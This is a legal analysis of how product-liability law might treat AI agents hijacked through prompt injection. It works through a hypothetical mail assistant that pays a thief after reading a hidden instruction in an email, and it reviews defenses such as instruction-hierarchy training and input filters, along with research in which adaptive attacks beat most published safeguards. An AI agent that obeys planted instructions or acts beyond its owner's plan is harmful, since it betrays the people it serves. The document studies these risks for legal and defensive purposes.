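Sixteen years later, the Supreme Court of California narrowed the first branch of its test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her 1982 Camaro. She claimed that the design of the car's frame and a bracket had let the left front wheel tear loose and smash the floor up into her feet. A jury awarded her $1.65 million. The court let the award stand but held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers have no idea how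 a wheel bracket should hold up in an oblique collision whose speed and angle the experts dispute. The test applies only when users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below the minimum safety they take for granted. The court's examples were cars that explode while idling at stoplights, lose their brakes on leaving the dealership, or roll over and catch fire in a two-mile-per-hour collision.

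In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the California Court of Appeal found a claim unsuitable for the consumer-expectations test. Mallory Harcourt had owned her Tesla for four days when she left the key fob inside with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in and put the car in gear, and it pinned her against a wall. The judges accepted that people may well expect a toddler to be unable to drive a car. They held that this was not enough, because nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so nearly every product would count as defective. They drew two kinds of suitable case from the Supreme Court's decisions, those where a familiar safety feature is missing in a familiar setting, such as a handhold on a city bus, and those involving an extreme malfunction.

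Lower courts have gone somewhat further, applying the test to airbags, collapsing car seats and asbestos, but they have refused to apply it to rare drug side effects, tyre-tread separation and car roofs in rollovers. Harcourt gave up her risk-benefit claim before trial and had no claim left when her consumer-expectations claim failed, so a hijack victim in California would be unwise to do the same.

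### How the states differ

Some states use the consumer-expectations test alone, which can hurt claimants when a danger is well known. In *Ahrens v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003), a federal appeals court applying Oklahoma law ruled for Ford in a case about a tractor sold without a seat belt, because the claimant had not shown that the danger was greater than an ordinary buyer would expect. Michigan and Texas, by contrast, had rejected the test by the time of *Soule*.

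California, Hawaii, Arizona and Alaska have let claimants use either test. Pennsylvania joined them in 2014 with *Tincher v. Omega Flex*. According to White and Williams' *Pennsylvania's Supreme Court Clarifies Pennsylvania's Strict Liability Standard*, the Tinchers alleged that lightning near their home had punctured a steel gas tube and started a fire. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a product fails the consumer-expectations test if its danger is "unknowable and unacceptable" to the ordinary consumer. It declined to make every claimant prove a reasonable alternative design, partly because such a rule would exempt novel products that have no alternative, which could have included AI agents.

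Other courts mix the tests. New Hampshire jurors weigh a product's risks against its usefulness to decide whether its danger exceeds what consumers expect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* treats consumer expectations, including those that marketing creates, as one factor in judging a design, not as an independent standard. The Institute regards this Restatement as superseding section 402A, but Gregory Keating noted in the online law journal Jotwell in 2022 that most states had not moved to risk-utility alone. The law professor Mark Geistfeld, in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (2025), finds that most courts now work risk-utility into an expectations framework. In those courts, the mail assistant's owner probably could not avoid an argument about better designs by basing the claim on consumer expectations.

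The two tests can still give opposite answers. Keating's example is *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, a New York case about a vehicle whose high, narrow build suited it to rough ground but made it surprisingly unstable on slick paved roads. The design passed the risk-utility test and failed the expectations test. A mail assistant might get the same split result. Its freedom to act on mail from strangers may be worth the risk to most businesses but unpleasantly surprise an owner who thought nobody else could give it orders.

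### The owner's argument

The claim needs three premises:

1. People expect an assistant to take orders only from its owner.
2. The mail assistant took an order from a stranger.
3. An assistant that does this is more dangerous than people expect.

The maker's first objection is that consumers have no settled expectations of a technology this new. California's judges showed some sympathy for this view in *Harcourt*, where they pointed out that the Tesla was "not a normal car", so assumptions about ordinary cars might not apply to it. The trial judge had also complained that Harcourt made only broad statements about what the car should have prevented and named no objective feature that consumers could judge. A court could make the same complaint about the expectation that "strangers should not be able to command my assistant".

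The owner can reply that the expectation is about the job, not the technology. People have had assistants for a long time, and they expect an assistant not to pay anyone who writes in asking for money. The owner should also be more specific than Harcourt was and say that an email could get this product to send money, without asking, to an account the owner had never paid. That looks more like the bus without a handhold. Harcourt's accident also began with what the court regarded as an unusual misuse, whereas the owner used the mail assistant for its intended purpose by asking it to deal with the overnight mail.

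In California, a survey of what owners expect might never reach the jury. Under *Soule*, experts may not tell jurors what ordinary consumers expect when the jurors can judge that for themselves. The court left room for evidence about a product with a limited group of users, if their expectations lie outside common experience, and a survey of small businesses that use mail assistants might qualify. Oregon's Supreme Court was more open to such evidence in *Heaton v. Ford Motor Co.* (1967), where it said that the record must supply a basis for the verdict if jurors have no experience to draw on. The survey questions would have to be narrow, such as whether text hidden in an email could make the assistant pay someone, because answers about whether people trust AI in general would prove very little. In Europe the standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect, so evidence of what they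 actually believe matters less, as a later section explains.

### Whether the failure is too technical

Most jurors understand a language model less well than a wheel bracket, so the maker will cite *Soule*. But the court in that case refused General Motors' request to bar the consumer-expectations test for all complex products. The test can still apply when experts must explain how the product failed, but the jury must be able to judge the result.

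An earlier California case, *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), shows how this can work. A dockboard, the spring-loaded plate that bridges a loading dock and a truck, flew apart hours after a forklift struck it and injured a worker. Experts debated whether its parts should have withstood the forklift. The appeals court thought a juror who had never seen a dockboard could still say, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." An owner might hope jurors would react the same way to an assistant that sent $88,000 to a thief because of a sentence the owner could not see.

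Some hijacks are more complicated. EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's safeguards, and a jury asked how well those safeguards should have worked together would be in much the same position as the jury in *Soule*. California's courts have divided even over airbags. One court let jurors use their own expectations about an airbag that failed to open in a high-impact crash, while another did not let them do so in a case about a low-impact crash.

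The maker has a better objection to the second premise, which is that human bookkeepers pay forged invoices too. If the assistant paid because the fifth email looked like a genuine bill from a supplier, it did no worse than a careful employee might have done, and most business owners know that such frauds happen. But an owner does not expect the assistant to obey an instruction hidden behind the invoice. A human bookkeeper would not see that instruction, and probably wouldn't obey it if they did.

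The owner may therefore have to prove that the planted instruction, and not the false invoice, caused the payment. The emails that Sublime Security observed in October 2026 contained both. If circumstantial evidence is not enough to separate their effects, the owner would need the provider's logs or a test showing that the assistant does not pay the same invoice without the hidden text. The test would need many repetitions because a model can behave differently from one run to the next.

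### Publicity about prompt injection

Under comment i, a danger that ordinary buyers already recognize does not make a product defective. A knife is the usual example. Researchers have published warnings about prompt injection since 2022, and the maker could argue that everyone knows about the danger by now.

But the test depends on what ordinary buyers know, and most of those warnings were addressed to security professionals. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), the claimant had developed toxic shock syndrome in February 1980, when evidence linking the illness to tampons was accumulating but the public was not yet generally aware of it. A California appeals court held that she had every right to expect that a seemingly innocuous product would not make her seriously ill. On that reasoning, owners will have weaker claims over later hijacks as news of prompt injection spreads.

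General awareness that AI makes mistakes should not count for much either. The owner's complaint is about a particular danger, and a person can know that chatbots get facts wrong without knowing that a stranger's email can make an agent use the owner's bank account.

Another reply comes from *Barker*, where the court refused to let the public's low expectations of a dangerous product reduce the maker's responsibility. It relied on an earlier case in which a jury could find a power mower defective because of an unguarded hole, even though anyone could see the hole. This stops the maker from using low expectations as a complete defence, but the claimant must then win under the second branch. In a state that uses only the expectations test, enough publicity about the danger could defeat the claim.

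### What the maker promised

Advertising can lead consumers to expect a level of safety that they would not expect from experience alone. Louise Hauter bought her thirteen-year-old son Fred a "Golfing Gizmo", a golf ball on a cord tied to an elastic line between two pegs. The box said "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". Fred swung a seven-iron and apparently caught the cord with the club. The ball hit him on the head and caused brain damage. The jury found for the sellers, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the Supreme Court of California agreed with the judge on all the family's theories: misrepresentation, breach of warranty and defective design.

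The sellers had argued that everybody knows golf is dangerous, and that the Gizmo was safe when a player hit the ball squarely. The court answered that the danger of a ball looping back on a cord came from the Gizmo, not from golf. It added that the sellers had designed the product for beginners, who rarely hit the ball squarely. The court considered what the buyer reasonably believed, regardless of what the sellers had meant.

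A maker who advertises that an assistant "acts only on your instructions" is in a similar position. It could hardly argue later that the claim covered only mail from honest senders, since a mail assistant has to read whatever arrives. A vaguer claim, such as "built with security in mind", is closer to sales talk, although the Supreme Court of California noted that courts were becoming less willing to excuse broad claims about quality as mere opinion.

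Advertising also changes how people behave. The treatise writer David Owen, whom the Pennsylvania Supreme Court quotes at length in *Tincher*, argues that assurances of safety are valuable because they let buyers stop protecting themselves and attend to other things. Agents appeal to buyers for much the same reason. An owner who believes the assurance stops checking outgoing payments and may not notice a hijack until the money is gone.

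### People who never chose the agent

The accounting firm's client, whose money the hijacked assistant sent to a thief, had no expectations of the assistant. In a caveat to Section 402A, included in the extract in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the drafters expressed no opinion on whether the rule covers harm to anyone other than users and consumers. California extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), partly because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one.

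That settles whether a bystander can sue but not whose expectations count. If the buyer's expectations count, the client benefits when the firm believed the assistant was safe. But if the firm had read about prompt injection and decided to take the risk with its clients' money, its expectations would be low, and the client's claim against the maker would be weaker because of a decision the client had no part in. A court could avoid this odd result by considering what the public assumes about software that handles other people's money. Otherwise the client would do better under the risk-utility test, which does not depend on anyone's expectations.

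### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Geistfeld, who teaches at New York University, is one of two reporters, or principal drafters, for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project. In a July 2026 article, he defends the expectations test on the unusual ground that it would protect AI makers from too much liability.

Geistfeld begins with the malfunction theory, which lets a claimant prove a defect from the way a product failed, without tracing the cause. He reads the Third Restatement as treating malfunctions, like manufacturing defects, as departures from what the maker evidently intended. That approach works for a conventional airbag, which the maker intends to open when certain physical triggers occur. If the triggers do not occur and the airbag stays shut, it has done what the maker intended, even if a passenger is hurt.

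AI safeguards are different because developers typically frame them as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The maker therefore intends the safe outcome itself, so any harm the safeguard was meant to prevent departs from that intention and counts as a malfunction, however careful the maker was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because adding a safeguard exposes the maker to strict liability whenever the safeguard fails.

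Suppose the mail assistant's maker has trained its model to ignore instructions found in emails, and the training stops 9,999 planted instructions out of 10,000. The other one gets through and the owner loses money. If the maker intended the assistant never to obey an email, that single failure is a malfunction and the maker is strictly liable. A competitor that hadn't trained its model this way would not have expressed that intention. The owner could still challenge the competitor's design, but would have a stronger malfunction claim against the first maker, even though its product is better.

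Courts might not go this far. A maker could reply that its intended design was the trained model, not the goal of the training. The Third Restatement's rule on inferring a defect also requires that the incident be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. The maker would face the added liability only if a court accepted the goal as the design.

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A. He builds on Michael Green's *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009), which disputes George Priest's claim that the section's drafters had only manufacturing defects in mind. According to Green, they were thinking about how products performed, whatever caused a failure. A gun that fires in its owner's hand without a trigger pull is defective, and no one needs to determine whether its design or manufacture was at fault.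 Geistfeld would apply that idea to AI by asking whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect perfection, so one failure in 10,000 need not be a malfunction.

This history also limits the theory. Green agrees with Priest that nobody in 1964 meant section 402A to settle how much safety a maker should build into a design. An assistant that pays a thief fits the malfunction idea fairly well, but whether the maker should instead have stopped 99,999 instructions out of 100,000 is a question about how much safety to build in. Geistfeld's fellow reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan, would rely mainly on negligence to govern the development and release of the large general-purpose models that products like the mail assistant depend on. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so Geistfeld's view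 may not cover stolen money even if the Institute adopts it.

Under the restored test, the result would depend heavily on what the maker had told its customers. A maker that advertised complete protection would be liable for the one failure in 10,000. A maker that disclosed the failure rate might not be, provided that customers understood it. An owner who had read only the average rate, even an accurate one, would not know what to expect, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, someone who sent 10,000 different emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

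Users who were clearly warned have the weakest claim under this test. If the maker warns that the assistant may obey instructions hidden in emails, a hijack is no longer more dangerous than the customer expected, even though the customer still cannot predict the next one. Geistfeld's argument concerns inherent dangers, so a maker should not be able to rely on it for a danger that a better design would have removed. A later section covers whether a warning can ever excuse a poor design.

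According to Keating's review in Jotwell, Geistfeld's earlier article *Strict Products Liability 2.0* (2021) argues for judging a design by what a well-informed consumer would accept, rather than by what actual consumers put up with because the market offers nothing safer. On Geistfeld's view, cars without airbags were defective even though buyers knew the airbags were missing. A warned owner could likewise argue that no informed buyer would accept an assistant that pays new accounts without asking. Keating doubts that this test gives courts enough guidance, since well-informed people want different amounts of safety. For example, a firm that pays forty new suppliers a week might gladly take a risk that a firm paying two a year would find absurd.

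## The risk-utility test and the burden of showing a better design

The busy firm and the quiet one disagree about how much danger a convenience is worth. Courts can use the risk-utility test to settle that kind of disagreement, usually by comparing the product with a safer version the maker could have sold.

The test's arithmetic comes from a negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

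B < P × L

For the mail assistant, P is the chance of a hijack, L is the loss from one, and B is the burden of a safeguard in money and lost convenience. Since a safeguard rarely removes the whole risk, B is best compared with the part of P × L that the safeguard would remove.

### Wade's factors

In 1973 the law dean John Wade proposed a longer list for product cases, and New Jersey's highest court adopted it five years later. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, gives the factors roughly as follows:

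1. how useful the product is to its user and to the public;
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be;
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need;
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive;
5. whether users could avoid the danger by taking care;
6. whether users know of the danger, from general knowledge or from warnings;
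7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or through insurance.

Both sides could use this list. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of the Atlas browser's agent to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. The mail assistant's maker could cite similar advice and blame the owner for asking the assistant to deal with the overnight mail. But New Jersey courts look at what foreseeable users in general can do, not at what one claimant knew. People buy a mail assistant to make broad requests. The maker's ability to spread losses also favours the owner, although New Jersey judges keep that factor from the jury.

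The drafters of the Third Restatement criticised Wade's list because it did not direct jurors to the feature that the claimant said was missing. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009), by the Restatement's two reporters, distinguishes between weighing a whole category of product and weighing one change to a design. A jury could ask whether the world is better off with mail assistants, or whether this assistant should have had a payment limit. According to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never held a maker liable merely because a whole category does more harm than good.

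### What counts as a better design

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective when its foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Twerski and Henderson write that they meant this test to state Hand's formula in plain words. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls the alternative design requirement the most notable and controversial feature of the Restatement.

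Twerski and Henderson reviewed ten years of decisions and concluded that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the claimant has plausible proof of an alternative design. They were defending their own work, and Keating's observation that most states had not moved to the risk-utility test alone seems to contradict them. Both findings can be right, because a judge may require proof of an alternative design before letting a case go to trial and then instruct the jury partly in terms of consumer expectations.

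The alternative design must have been feasible when the maker sold the product. Under comment f to section 2, the claimant does not need a prototype if a qualified expert can testify that the design was practical. Feasibility depends largely on which safeguard the claimant proposes. David C lists a 2025 paper from Google and ETH Zurich among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through an agent's design, so a person whose agent was hijacked in 2024 could hardly blame the maker for not using that method. That person could more easily argue that the maker should have limited payments, since payment limits are much older than language models.

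The alternative must also reduce harm overall, not just prevent the accident in question. In *Self v. General Motors*, which the Supreme Court of California discusses in *Barker*, a car exploded in a crash and a passenger blamed the position of the fuel tank. The court had to consider whether moving the tank would have caused more injuries in more common kinds of accident. Similarly, a mail assistant that discarded all messages from unknown senders would have stopped the fifth email, but it might also discard a real fraud warning from a bank.

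Cost and lost usefulness also matter. Comment f includes the effects on production, maintenance and the range of products that consumers can choose from. A New Jersey statute gives the maker a complete defence if no practical and feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without "substantially impairing" the product's function. David C discusses one fix whose author, The Record reports, acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The parties will therefore argue over what the mail assistant's function is. An approval step badly impairs an assistant bought to pay bills unattended, but if the owner bought it to handle the mail, a question about one unfamiliar account every few days impairs it very little.

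Even a claimant who proves all of this might lose, because several designs of the same product can be reasonably safe, and the maker does not have to choose the best one.

### California's shift of the burden

California puts most of this burden on the maker. Under the second branch of *Barker*, the claimant has to show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The court reasoned that the maker knows the most about technical matters such as the feasibility and cost of another design, and that strict liability exists partly to spare injured people the difficulties of proving negligence.

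In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), Chief Justice Bird considered how much a claimant must show before the burden shifts to the manufacturer. The court found it enough that a bus passenger had shown she had no bar to grab when a sharp turn threw her from her seat. The mail assistant's owner could make a similar showing with a record of the email, the payment and the missing approval step.

The evidence about alternatives at Ray Barker's trial suggests what a hijack case would involve. His expert testified that the loader needed outriggers, arms that extend to the ground and steady the machine. The maker's expert replied that no competing loader with a similar reach had them, but conceded that a competitor offered them as an option on a taller model. The defence also argued that a seat belt would have made it harder for the operator to escape in an emergency. An owner suing over a hijack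 would look for a rival assistant that requires the user's approval before paying a new account or, better still, an approval setting that the maker itself sells as an extra.

The shift matters more for agents than for loaders. An outsider can measure a loader, but the maker of a hosted agent holds the attack tests, the data on running costs and the records of how often customers accept or refuse approval requests. In a state that follows section 2(b), the owner has to obtain that evidence through the court and pay an expert to explain it. An owner who lost $300 is unlikely to do that outside a class action.

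### An agent that changes every week

A loader stays much as it was when it left the factory, but an AI agent may change while people are using it. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that it had trained a new version of the Atlas agent's model against attacks found by its own automated attacker, and that it had already rolled this version out to all users, which changed their product without a new purchase.

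Suppose the mail assistant's owner subscribed in January, has renewed every month since, and loses money when the assistant is hijacked in June. The time of sale might be January, the June renewal, or the moment of the hijack, when the maker's computers were running the latest version. The maker would prefer January, since fewer defences existed then. The New Jersey statute refers to the time when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a hosted agent arguably never leaves it.

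The most sensible version to judge is the one running at the time of the hijack. The rule protects makers from blame for not acting on knowledge they acquired too late to change what they had sold, but this maker could still change its product. The maker could reasonably reply that the Third Restatement generally imposes no duty to recall a product and improve it, and that judging each week's version would create such a duty indirectly. But a recall is slow and expensive, whereas this maker was already changing the product every week.

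Frequent updates also complicate the evidence. If the maker adds an approval step the week after the hijack, the federal rules of evidence bar the owner from using that change to prove a defect. The owner may still use the change to show that the step was feasible, if the maker denies that it was. California's courts have been more willing to admit such evidence in strict liability cases. The owner will also want the court to order the maker to keep a copy of the old version, because nobody can test it once it is deleted.

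### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A million people use an agent, and each receives two planted instructions a year. One in a hundred of these instructions succeeds, and the average loss per hijack is $300. That makes 20,000 hijacks a year and an expected annual loss of $6 per user (2 × 0.01 × $300).

The maker could train the model to resist planted instructions, which costs $1 per user and halves the loss. It could add a confirmation gate on risky actions, which costs $1 and removes 55% of the loss. Or it could isolate the agent from most data and tools, which removes 95% of the loss but costs $5, including the value of the functions users lose. Each total below is the cost of the design plus the remaining loss.

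| Design | Cost per user | Total if the average loss is $300 | Total if the average loss is $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $6.00 | $60.00 |
| Training | $1 | $4.00 | $31.00 |
| Gate | $1 | $3.70 | $28.00 |
| Training and gate | $2 | $3.35 | $15.50 |
| Isolation | $5 | $5.30 | $8.00 |

Whether the agent is defective depends on which design the maker sold. With an average loss of $300, an agent with no safeguards fails the test because a $1 gate would have saved $3.30 per user. An agent with training alone also fails, because adding the gate costs another $1 and saves $1.65. A maker that sold training and the gate together can answer a claimant who demands isolation by showing that it would cost $3 more and save only $1.05. A maker that sold the isolated version also passes, even though its safeguard costs and expected losses add up to more, because the cheaper designs would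 have left users with more risk.

With an average loss of $3,000, spending the extra $3 on isolation saves $10.50 in expected losses, so the design with training and a gate is now defective. Isolation becomes worth its extra price at an average loss of about $860. Raising the attack success rate to 10% while keeping the original $300 loss would have the same effect as the $3,000 loss, so the parties have as much reason to dispute the success rate, which the next section examines, as the size of the loss. Isolation alone might not be enough. If a gate still removed 55% of the remaining losses, adding one would lower the total cost from $8 to $7.35.

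The $3.35 total assumes that training and the gate work independently, which may not be true. An instruction subtle enough to get past a well-trained model may also lead to an approval request that looks innocent. If the gate stopped only 40% of the attacks that got past the training, the total for the two together would be $3.80, slightly worse than for the gate alone.

Averages can also mislead. A $300 average loss could come from 300 hijacks, with one costing a business $88,000 and the rest costing about $7 each. A maker might then reasonably sell the isolated version to businesses and the gated one to everybody else. If it sold both groups the gated version, a business could argue that the jury should consider the risk to customers like itself.

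Putting a price on lost functions is harder than this arithmetic. A later section covers what researchers have measured for CaMeL, the design in the Google and ETH Zurich paper, but a benchmark cannot measure how much an owner would pay to avoid being interrupted.

### Whether the better design would have stopped this hijack

A claimant must also prove that the defect caused the loss, which can be difficult on the same numbers. Suppose the owner's agent had a gate but no training. Training would have cost $1 and saved $1.35, so the design fails the test. But a civil claimant ordinarily has to show that causation is more likely than not, and training stops only half of the attacks that get past the gate. On the statistics alone, this owner would lose the case despite proving a defect. An owner whose agent had training but no gate would have a slightly stronger case, because the gate stops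 55%.

Better evidence may be available. An expert could give the same email to a better-trained model several hundred times and count how often it follows the email's instructions. If the proposed design is an approval gate, the owner could testify whether they would have approved an $88,000 payment to an account they had never seen.

Courts also sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a federal appeals court's approach in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescribed drug. Under that approach, if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan considers this version of the rule unusually generous to claimants, but finds similar leniency throughout negligence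 law. An owner in a design case would have to persuade the court to apply that leniency there too.

### The defence that nobody can fix injection

Makers can cite good authority for the claim that nobody can eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. David C also doubts that a full fix is possible. A maker could show a jury both statements and argue that a product is not defective for lacking a fix that nobody knows how to build.

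But a claimant under section 2(b) may rely on a design that would have *reduced* the risk. No design in the worked example prevents every hijack, yet several are still defective. Under the New Jersey jury instructions, the maker must have reduced the risks as far as it could while keeping the product useful.

To reduce the danger, David C wants developers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may reveal the attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends that developers build the controls a human would have in a similar job. Many firms would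 not let a new bookkeeper pay an unknown account without a second signature, but the mail assistant could make such a payment without one.

A maker that relies on these statements therefore also proves that the industry knew of ways to limit the danger. The statements help the maker more when the claimant's proposed alternative is a better filter. OpenAI reports that programs that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, and David C warns that attackers can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. The statements also help a maker that has already adopted the controls OpenAI recommends. Its customers will still suffer an occasional hijack, and some of them will be unable to show a better design.

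A claimant with no alternative design to offer could turn to comment e to section 2, which allows a court to impose liability anyway if a product is "manifestly unreasonable" because it is very dangerous and has little social use. The drafters' example is an exploding novelty cigar. David C's advice that a language model may be unsuitable where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk would support such an argument, but a mail assistant is far more useful than an exploding cigar. Victims of an agent that let any stranger's public post move its owner's money would not need comment e, because they could propose an obvious alternative, an agent that ignores strangers' posts.

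### Whether this is negligence under another name

Hand devised his formula for a negligence case, and many lawyers think the risk-utility test is still a negligence test. Twerski and Henderson agree. They kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of section 2(b) because many courts were attached to the phrase "strict liability", and because they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes that it no longer seems possible to deny that negligence principles control design cases. Ramakrishnan also considers the negligence and risk-utility tests quite close in content, and cites a 1998 California appeals court decision that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing a Chevrolet Blazer if the design was not defective.

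The Supreme Court of California rejected this view in *Barker*, holding that jurors should judge the product with the benefit of hindsight and that a maker who took every reasonable precaution can still be liable. Clune (2024) likewise argues that product liability developed as a separate kind of claim and that the Third Restatement fails to preserve the difference. Clune also objects that the Restatement lets judges end cases before trial, so jurors never weigh the factors. That could easily happen to an injection claimant who has no expert to describe a better design.

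Hindsight will not matter much in an injection case, because Wade's method was to assume that the maker knew of the danger and then ask whether it was negligent to sell the product, and makers of agents have in fact known of this danger since 2022. A maker's effort matters more. A precaution like OpenAI's automated attacker would help a company defend a negligence claim, but under *Barker* it would help only so far as it made the agent safer.

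Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for large general-purpose models partly because a jury told to compare designs may overlook how a company tested, updated and monitored its model. Developers arrive at a model's behaviour through trial and error in training, so it can be odd to call a bad tendency part of the design. Suppose the maker's testers find a new attack on Monday, a criminal uses it on Wednesday, and the maker releases a fix on Friday. The better model did not exist on Wednesday, so the owner has trouble proving an alternative design. In negligence, the owner can instead argue that the maker was too slow or should have suspended payments in the meantime.

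This objection applies more strongly to the company that trained the model than to the one that built the mail assistant, because the second company's decision to allow unapproved payments can properly be called a design choice.

Other writers doubt that the law has to choose. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that neither negligence nor product liability was made for systems that act partly on their own, and would treat an agent's safety architecture as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would keep ordinary product rules for tools that a person controls step by step, and would apply strict product liability, among other doctrines, to agents that depart from the user's plan without checking. Yao discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to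 pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. No attacker was involved, but the mail assistant's owner would complain about the same missing confirmation step.

Negligence law also seldom covers purely financial loss, so Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover agents that behave like human wrongdoers, and perhaps also agents that clearly fall short of the safety people expect. The second version suits the mail assistant better, because a bookkeeper deceived by a thief is usually careless at worst. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, without proof of what the developer did wrong. Neither change is established law. If courts adopted both, the owner who lost $88,000 could reach a jury without proving that the assistant is a product, that stolen money counts as property, or that a particular better design existed.

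## Teaching the model to rank instructions, and what attack tests show

The most obvious better design for the mail assistant is a model that ignores instructions from strangers. Developers have been training models to do this since 2024, and some publish figures on how often the training fails. Those figures are likely to become evidence in any lawsuit over a hijack, so it matters how testers produce them.

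### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argued that injection works because models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full administrative rights. Their remedy was to train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and finally whatever the tools return, such as web pages and emails.

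The model should still follow a low-ranking instruction if it fits the higher ones. If a user asks a developer's car-sales bot to speak Spanish, the bot should do so. If the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the order and carry on, or refuse if it can't.

To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. They also rewarded a second model for confusing the first with instructions planted in search results, and trained the first to answer as if those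 instructions weren't there.

Wallace and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and compared it with a copy trained without the new examples. Resistance to attack improved on all the main tests, by as much as 63% for attacks meant to extract the developer's confidential instructions. It also improved for instructions planted in the output of tools that the training had not covered. Simply describing the ranking in the developer's instructions worked much less well. The trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

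*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the method by using five ranks and making the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

The 2024 paper opens with the example of an email assistant that forwards the entire inbox after reading one message from a stranger, so by then the industry had a published description of this failure in the same kind of product.

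The ranking remains a learned tendency however good the training is, and no separate program checks that the model follows it. The theorem by Pant and colleagues rules out a guarantee from inside the model. Even perfect ranking would not stop the assistant from paying a forged invoice when its owner has told it to pay the overnight bills.

### Filters

Many makers also put a filter in front of the model, usually a smaller model that estimates whether incoming text contains an injection and blocks whatever it flags. A maker can add one without retraining the main model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields.

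A filter misses some attacks, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak, and it also blocks some honest mail. If it wrongly blocks one honest email in 200, an owner who receives a hundred a day loses one every two days, and some of those will be customer orders. The maker can loosen the filter, but then more attacks get through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so filters could have caught them only by blocking much more honest text. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

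Safeguards added around a model can greatly reduce successful attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, against an attacker program that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, 7.6% with older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. This comparison is persuasive for a claimant because the maker removed more than four-fifths of the successful attacks while keeping the same model and product.

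### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many developers test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. Testing it against an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack to get past that defence, can give very different results.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team used automated attacks that improved through repeated trials, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

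One of the 12, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injection. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time with an adaptive attacker. The team also tested four filters. Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a smaller set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

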